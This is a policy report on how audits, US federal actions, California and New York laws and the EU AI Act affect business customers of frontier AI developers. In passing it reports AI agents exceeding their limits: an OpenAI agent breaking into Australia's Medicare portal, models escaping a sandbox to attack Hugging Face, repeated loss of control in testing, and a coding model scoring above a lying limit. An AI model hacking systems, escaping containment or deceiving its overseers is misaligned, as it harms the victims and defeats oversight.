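The last two steps are modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do. Business customers would gain little from the cap because their contracts already limit what they can recover. The records would help them more, since these could show whether a developer knew about a fault before selling them the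 model.

The paper also argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts may treat a common practice as negligent if it was unreasonable. In 1932, a court held a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. An injured outsider could similarly argue that a developer should have followed a well-known safety standard that its rivals ignored. Anthropic's contract terms would still exclude most of its customers' losses, even when the company is negligent.

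Freedman and Hadfield support a different approach, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. It would license Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They expect licensing to create a market for verification, and they think METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. They also expect it to help insurers, who now have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks.

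If a market lets developers choose and pay their verifiers, they will be tempted to hire the most lenient one. The power to withdraw a verifier's licence would discourage this, but only if the regulator checks some of the verifiers' work.

Customers would also need to know how much checking lay behind an opinion. Accountants offer two main levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor mostly interviews staff and reviews records, then reports that nothing it saw suggested a problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests much more of the evidence and states a positive opinion. For Anthropic's testing environment, limited assurance might mean reading the contractor's setup instructions and asking whether anyone had followed them, while reasonable assurance would mean trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

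### The objections to audits

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before its share sale, and even a very expensive audit would barely reduce that. A small company with one promising model might struggle to afford an audit, so a law could reasonably exempt it until its models became dangerous enough to need one. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation has not stifled innovation in aviation software, because it reduces companies' uncertainty about their liability.

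Secrecy is a more serious concern. An auditor might see unreleased models, jailbreaks that still work or the security arrangements for a model's weights, and each additional person with access could leak them. But the auditor can publish its opinion without publishing the evidence. Cloud companies already do something similar with SOC 2 reports, for which an independent accountant examines their security and other controls. Customers usually get the full report only after agreeing to keep it confidential.

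The lack of settled standards is the hardest problem. Anthropic has no fixed test for dangerous help with biological weapons, so an auditor could hardly certify that a model doesn't give any. A fixed checklist might make things worse. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry had allowed people to overlook uncomfortable safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

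An auditor can still answer simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who approved the release and whether anyone objected. For example, without settling what honesty means for a model, an auditor could have reported that xAI's coding model scored above the company's own limit on lying.

Audits also take time, and a Claude model typically lasts about a year, so an annual audit of one model could appear just before Anthropic retires it. It would make more sense to audit the company's procedures, which carry over between models, and to test each model separately before release.

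Both proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks, so neither would do much for a business whose access a developer cuts off by mistake. But an auditor could also review a random sample of 200 business account suspensions from the past year, check whether the developer had evidence for each one, gave a reason and answered any appeal, and publish how many failed these checks.

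## Has the US federal government replaced company discretion with public rules?

The US government became much more involved in release decisions during 2026, but it published few rules for making them. Businesses can find some of its reasons in court opinions, but there are still no federal criteria for who gets access to a restricted model and no federal office that hears appeals from businesses denied access.

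### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used Claude and, like many businesses, worried that its supplier could restrict the product or change how it behaved. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the later appeal ruling. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

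Then, on 27 February, Hegseth announced on social media that, with immediate effect, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". No ordinary customer could do this. The law firm Venable quotes the post in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

Taken literally, this covered work unrelated to the military. If the regional insurer's software vendor also sold a scheduling program to the Navy, the vendor would have had to give up either the Navy contract or Claude. The insurer could then have lost its claims program because of a dispute about weapons.

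The formal order was narrower and allowed more time. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, three times the notice Anthropic promises before it retires a model. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider ban. By April, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it for other customers. The vendor could then have kept Claude in the insurer's program if it removed it from the Navy's.

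### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws. This led to separate cases in separate courts, and the company won one and lost the other, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. She described the government's record as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after designating it.

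The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced a restriction in its contract.

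The majority's reading could apply to any frontier developer, because they all shape their models through training. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A contractor that replaces Claude with another American model could therefore have to switch again.

The Pentagon's underlying concern was reasonable. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Thayer (2026), of the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control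 over lawful uses.

That is a good reason to find another supplier but a weaker reason to apply the label. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that the government could simply have stopped doing business with the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. The majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely without first examining every contractor's use of Claude.

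Anthropic received reasons and a form of appeal, but late. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, 16 days after the formal decision, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Contractors had no part in that exchange. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, weighing the military's needs against financial harm to "a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But contractors were also harmed financially, because they had to pay to replace Claude.

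On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until a court rules otherwise, contractors should plan to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

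### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government test certain models shortly before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of a wider effort to remove regulation, alongside a December 2025 order aimed at differing state laws.

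The order gave customers no assurance that a model would stay on sale. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

The administration finished a detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August. According to Semafor's reporting, as summarised in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies that month and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. By 9 September the White House had not published it, though more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written to ask for its release.

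The coalition plausibly argues that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers. Suppose a large developer and a small one both plan to launch a coding model in March. If only the large one knows which abilities attract a review and how long reviews usually take, it can promise its customers a date, while the small one has to guess. A bank might reasonably prefer the developer with a date, even if the other model is better.

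Supporters of a flexible approach can point to how quickly AI rules go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier report by the House's AI task force. Anthropic has had to redefine its threshold for automated research twice since February. If Congress had written the first definition into law, changing it would have taken another law. Vice President JD Vance also prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

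This is a strong argument against detailed legislation, but it doesn't justify secrecy. The White House could publish which models it reviews, how long reviews take and how a developer can dispute a finding, while keeping the test questions confidential. It could revise the document every few months. Anthropic already publishes each revision of its safety framework, so frequent revision doesn't require secrecy.

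### Government approval of partner lists

On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners in Glasswing and Daybreak, their limited-release programmes for security work. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the approvals came under a federal programme called Gold Eagle. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

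Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but other facts support their account. The US government was restricting British banks' access to Mythos that month, and by October Anthropic was working with the government to review applications for its highest security tier.

The White House could also be formally right that a developer was free to refuse. But the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Fable 5 less than three weeks before the report. Anthropic had just learned how quickly the government could stop it from selling a model, and would have had good reason to cooperate.

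Calling the programme voluntary makes it harder for a rejected business to challenge the result. US courts generally review an agency's final decisions, not its informal advice. Legion LegalTech could sue over Fable 5 because the Commerce Department had issued a formal order. If a security firm were left off the Glasswing list, the government could say that Anthropic had made the decision, and Anthropic could say that it lacked the government's approval. Neither has published a rule requiring it to give the firm reasons.

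Government involvement could help because officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, and they have no interest in winning the excluded firm's business for Claude. But in July the administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts. Businesses would have more reason to trust the administration's judgement about Anthropic's partners if it published its criteria.

### The "morally binding" commitment

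On 29 September, Trump hosted the leaders of the biggest AI companies at the White House, where they signed what he called a "morally binding" agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories to its four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its main requests are that each developer:

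- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- give a team the power to stop models from breaking into computer systems
- hire outside auditors or evaluators to check that its controls work
- have an independent board committee review the findings and the company's response.

The developer chooses its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls and asking it to examine only a few of them, or by opening all its records to a firm with which it had no other business. This gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter standards.

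The auditor's reports stay within the company. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that the committee receiving them is each company's own board. At Meta, the directors reading an unfavourable report would owe their seats to Zuckerberg. No public authority gets a copy, and the published accounts of the agreement mention no duty to show one to customers.

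A recent incident shows why it matters who receives the reports. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The four commitments set no deadline for telling the victim, so a developer could wait just as long again without breaking them.

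The White House announced no sanctions. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify them. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. Those agencies might investigate a crime, but they are of little use to a business that wants to know why its account was suspended.

The agreement may still help customers a little. A company that has publicly promised outside audits will find it awkward to refuse to tell a large customer who the auditor was. A false answer might support a claim for misrepresentation. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

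On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Görgen notes that the order keeps the old legal definition for the new term. It also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a different definition to Congress, which could eventually affect which products a federal law covers.

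### The task force and the FTC

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to manage the government's relations with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law.

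The morning after the September agreement was signed, Ferguson revealed that his agency, the FTC, was already investigating several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers (Austin 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). The FTC could eventually require a developer to stop misleading its customers, but it doesn't resolve individual complaints. A company in Belo's position could therefore report what had happened but not expect the agency to restore its account.

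Austin worries that the administration can approve whatever cooperation between companies it likes and threaten the rest with competition law. The agreement appears to allow developers to meet regularly to set safety standards. But before they signed it, Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development.

Customers can't easily plan around a government that has pressed AI companies both to hold back and to move faster. In June it forced Anthropic to stop supplying a model over a safety concern. By September the president was threatening companies that moved too slowly. A developer that finds a dangerous fault the week before a launch now has to consider how officials will react to either a launch or a delay.

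### Bills in Congress

A new Congress sits from 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control both houses, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any bill not enacted by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, Duball reports, so a new law would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

Congress has several proposals that supporters could bring back, and they would affect businesses very differently. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would create licensed verifiers. A bank could rely on their independent opinion about catastrophic risks, but it would learn nothing from that opinion about whether its own access was secure.

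The House's January bill on remote access would resolve much of the legal doubt about orders like the one that stopped Fable 5. But without a requirement to publish standards and give notice, it could also make such orders easier to issue.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Businesses would at least have a public list of what the law prohibited, though it might include products they already use.

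Developers are trying to influence the next bill. The day before the White House signing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Senate Majority Leader John Thune suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

### What developers and critics want

The big AI companies disagree about how much power the government should have over a release. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compare the main policy statements of five companies:

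| Company | Review of new models | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test a model and block its release | Yes, with random assignment as one way to keep assessors independent |
| OpenAI | CAISI, the existing federal testing centre, would become the main testing body; no position on blocking releases | Every state law should require them |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual, by established audit firms |
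| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator would license models | Part of the licensing system |
| Meta | No review before release, but officials could see partly trained models | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's proposal would limit the company's own discretion the most. It would also suit a company that can afford to satisfy an agency's tests, and some smaller competitors have objected to the large developers' proposals. Randomly assigning assessors would address one of Desai's concerns by preventing developers from choosing lenient ones.

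Google wants auditors to start by checking whether a company followed its own stated process. This test is modest, but auditors could start applying it soon. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the United States' lead. His policy essay doesn't mention outside audits, although Meta has now signed an agreement that calls for them.

Business customers are almost absent from these proposals. Google asks for three procedural protections for companies facing an audit, but in the comparison, no company proposes similar protections for a customer that loses access to a model.

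Critics mostly speak for the public, but some of their demands would also help businesses. Austin wants representative, transparent and accountable institutions, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing AI's harms requires "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. Liability could matter more to business customers than a licensing agency, because the standard contracts exclude liability for most of the losses they would suffer in an interruption. Congress could limit those exclusions, but a law about catastrophic harm probably wouldn't include such limits unless business customers asked for them.

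OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a private organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and plan to launch it by early 2027. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that FINRA works only because the SEC supervises it, and SAFA would have no such supervisor.

FINRA also runs an arbitration service for investors, and a brokerage firm generally has to take part if its customer brings a claim. With a similar service, a company like Belo could ask someone outside Anthropic to review its suspension. SAFA's reported plans cover only pre-release testing and incident reporting.

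## What do the California, New York and EU AI laws give business customers?

California and the EU require frontier developers to publish information about safety, and New York will from January 2027. None of their AI laws gives a business the right to keep using a model or to be compensated for losing access to it. The EU offers the most to firms that build products on a model. These firms have a right to technical information about the model and can complain to the European Commission if the developer breaks the rules.

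### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly all qualify.

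A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a nerve agent, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control. An ordinary outage would not count, even if it stopped work at a million businesses for a day.

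The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the developer's own use of its models, but the developer sets the thresholds and can change them. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the revised framework and its reasons, so customers might not learn of the change until a month later.

Customers get more from the transparency report that a developer must publish by the time it releases a new model. The report must give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Developers must also give people a way to contact them, but SB 53 doesn't require them to reply. A web form like the one Anthropic offered Belo would probably be enough.

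SB 53's duty to publish a report probably covers limited releases such as Claude Mythos Preview, because the law applies whenever a developer makes a model available to a third party for use. A security firm that Anthropic left off its partner list could then read about the model's risks, but Anthropic would not have to explain how it chose its partners.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will send the governor and legislature an annual summary that doesn't identify the developers. Customers can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review reports from the public.

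SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and warn the attorney general about a danger or a violation. Customers could benefit indirectly, since an employee may know about a problem that no outside test of the model would find.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes on average.

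### California's cases against developers

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

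KQED reads that exception as covering OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they could deceive OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived the company, not just escaped. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that there is more work to do.

Even under a stricter reporting duty, the businesses at risk might not learn of an incident. If Anthropic's models had planted malware in the systems of the regional insurer's vendor, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to tell the state, but not the vendor or the insurer.

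California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled its customers about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

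Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that it has received little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state with subpoena power can't get a full list of incidents, a customer sending a security questionnaire is unlikely to do better. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

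The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state's most important action against a frontier developer so far therefore relies, at least in large part, on laws much older than frontier AI. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public.

Private parties who have lost money or property can also sue under the unfair competition law. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If they won, business customers would wait longer for better models.

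A customer could try to enforce SB 53 through the same unfair competition law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices. These can include breaches of other statutes, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. But a private plaintiff can get only a court order or its own money back, not damages for lost business. California courts have also sometimes refused to let corporate customers use this law in disputes over their own contracts, and the arbitration clauses in those contracts would be another obstacle.

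### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York.

Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought the Act close to SB 53. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Developers will also have to report safety incidents.

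The biggest difference between New York's law and California's is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can write and enforce rules under the Act. It could therefore require more detail from developers without new legislation. When Governor Hochul announced her agreement with lawmakers in December 2025, her office said penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

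These are improvements for the public, but a New York business that loses access to the model it uses in February 2027 will still have to rely on its contract. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned developers that the Justice Department might challenge New York's law.

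A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override it, which lawyers call pre-emption, or a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

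Congress has not agreed to pre-empt state AI laws. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In June 2026 a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

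Customers might have gained from that exchange if they could have read the audit results. Pre-empting the state laws without replacing them would be worse for customers, although they would lose little that affects their access to a model. Developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required it, and most would probably continue, but no law would require them to explain why they dropped an awkward section. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the different state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

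### What the EU requires from developers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2027, but did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act. Few customers will notice the deadline, because developers will have retired many of these models, such as GPT-4o, by then.

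Article 53 requires a developer to give information to firms that build its model into their own AI systems. The information must help them understand what the model can and can't do, and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes:

- the tasks the model is for and the acceptable use policy
- its release date, how the developer distributes it, and its licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
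- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and source of its training data, where applicable.

If the insurer's vendor sold its program in France, the vendor could use this right to find out the length of the longest claims letter the model can read at once. The vendor could not demand a retirement date or advance notice of a price rise, and the information on the list would not have shown that the new model's drafts would be vaguer about amounts. The developer must keep the information up to date, but the Act sets no minimum notice for changing the model.

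Developers have further duties under Article 55 if a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU from its capabilities. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed it by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Both must still obey the Act and show in other ways that they meet the duties covered by the chapters they did not sign.

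Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice promised to answer a downstream firm's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Meta and xAI did not sign that chapter. Their customers have the same right to information under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, but without the deadline.

The safety chapter's reporting rules are also broader than California's. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could well qualify. But the report goes to the Commission, and customers have no right to see it.

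### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to fix a problem. Under Article 93, it can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be almost $1 billion, or about 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

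The European Commission can examine a model much more closely than most outside evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for source code, model weights and the same access that employees have. It can also make a developer switch off logging so that the developer doesn't see how the Commission tests the model. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

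Customers could also lose access to a model because of these powers. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Developers get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but the regulation sets no notice period for customers before an emergency withdrawal, so a French firm could lose its model as abruptly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

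The Commission would at least have to act on grounds set out in public law, and the developer could challenge its decision in the EU's courts. Customers could not count on a challenge, because the developer might prefer to fix the model quietly and keep good relations with its regulator. No fine or withdrawal order against a frontier developer appears to be public so far.

### The right to complain about a supplier

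Article 89 lets "downstream providers" complain to the Commission about the developer of a model they use. A downstream provider is a firm that builds a model into an AI system and sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. The insurer's vendor would qualify, but the insurer would not because it only uses the vendor's program. The insurer might qualify if it built its own program on Claude.

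The European Commission published the complaints procedure on 31 July 2026. According to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm emails a signed form explaining why it qualifies and what the developer did wrong, preferably with evidence, and then gets a reference number. The Commission promises to examine the complaint but gives no deadline for a decision. If it opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to close them without a fine, it must first let the complainant comment.

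The complaint channel covers only the developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55. A vendor could complain that Anthropic had refused to disclose the model's maximum input size, but not that Anthropic had suspended the vendor's account by mistake, because those articles don't regulate suspensions.

Firms that use a developer's own product, as Belo did, can instead use the Commission's general complaints tool, which covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. ChatGPT is one example. But the complaint must concern a breach of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A European company in Belo's position would struggle to find a rule that a mistaken suspension had broken.

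Complaining may also be risky. PPC Land points out that the complainant must give its name, the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the developer can access the file to defend itself. Anthropic can end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and the AI Act does not expressly forbid it from doing this to a customer that has complained. A vendor with one product built on Claude would probably have its lawyers write to Anthropic several times before complaining to the Commission.

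No complaint by a downstream provider appears to be public. The channel is only four months old and the Commission handles complaints confidentially, so this doesn't prove that nobody has used it.

A successful complaint could get the vendor its missing information but no money, because any fine would go to public funds. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, won't help either, because only individuals can claim under them. A business would have to sue under its contract or national law, and the developer's limits on damages might still apply.

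### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. It probably covers hosted AI models, because it applies to services that give on-demand network access to shared, scalable computing resources, and a frontier model's API fits that description quite well. However, the Act does not mention such models by name, and no court appears to have settled the question.

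If the Act applies, a supplier can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. The switch should then normally take no more than 30 days, and the supplier must keep the service running in the meantime and let the customer take its data. From 12 January 2027, the supplier may not charge for the switch itself.

Customers who switch suppliers can take their data but not the model. The insurer's vendor could export its stored letters, its instructions to Claude and its usage records, but it would have to rewrite the instructions and test them on another developer's model. A customer that had fine-tuned a model could ask for its training examples, but the supplier could probably withhold the resulting weights as a trade secret.

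The Act also doesn't treat penalties for leaving early as switching charges. In the earlier example, OpenAI could still demand the $600,000 left on the customer's minimum commitment. The duty to keep a service running helps only a customer that has chosen to leave, and does not stop a supplier from retiring a model or suspending an account.

### Do these laws make voluntary promises enforceable?

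Supporters argue that transparency laws hold developers to their commitments while leaving room for the technology to change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. One of the report's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become an Anthropic executive.

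xAI's limit on dishonesty, which its coding model seemed to exceed in 2025, is a good test of this argument. If the same limit were in xAI's SB 53 framework today, California could sue for up to $1 million. xAI could repeat its defence that the limit did not cover coding models, but it would have to persuade a court. Before SB 53, it had to persuade only its critics.

xAI could avoid the problem, however, by removing the limit before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, not for weakening it.

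Developers can also leave their stricter promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and Gallagher objects that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic meets the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to meet.

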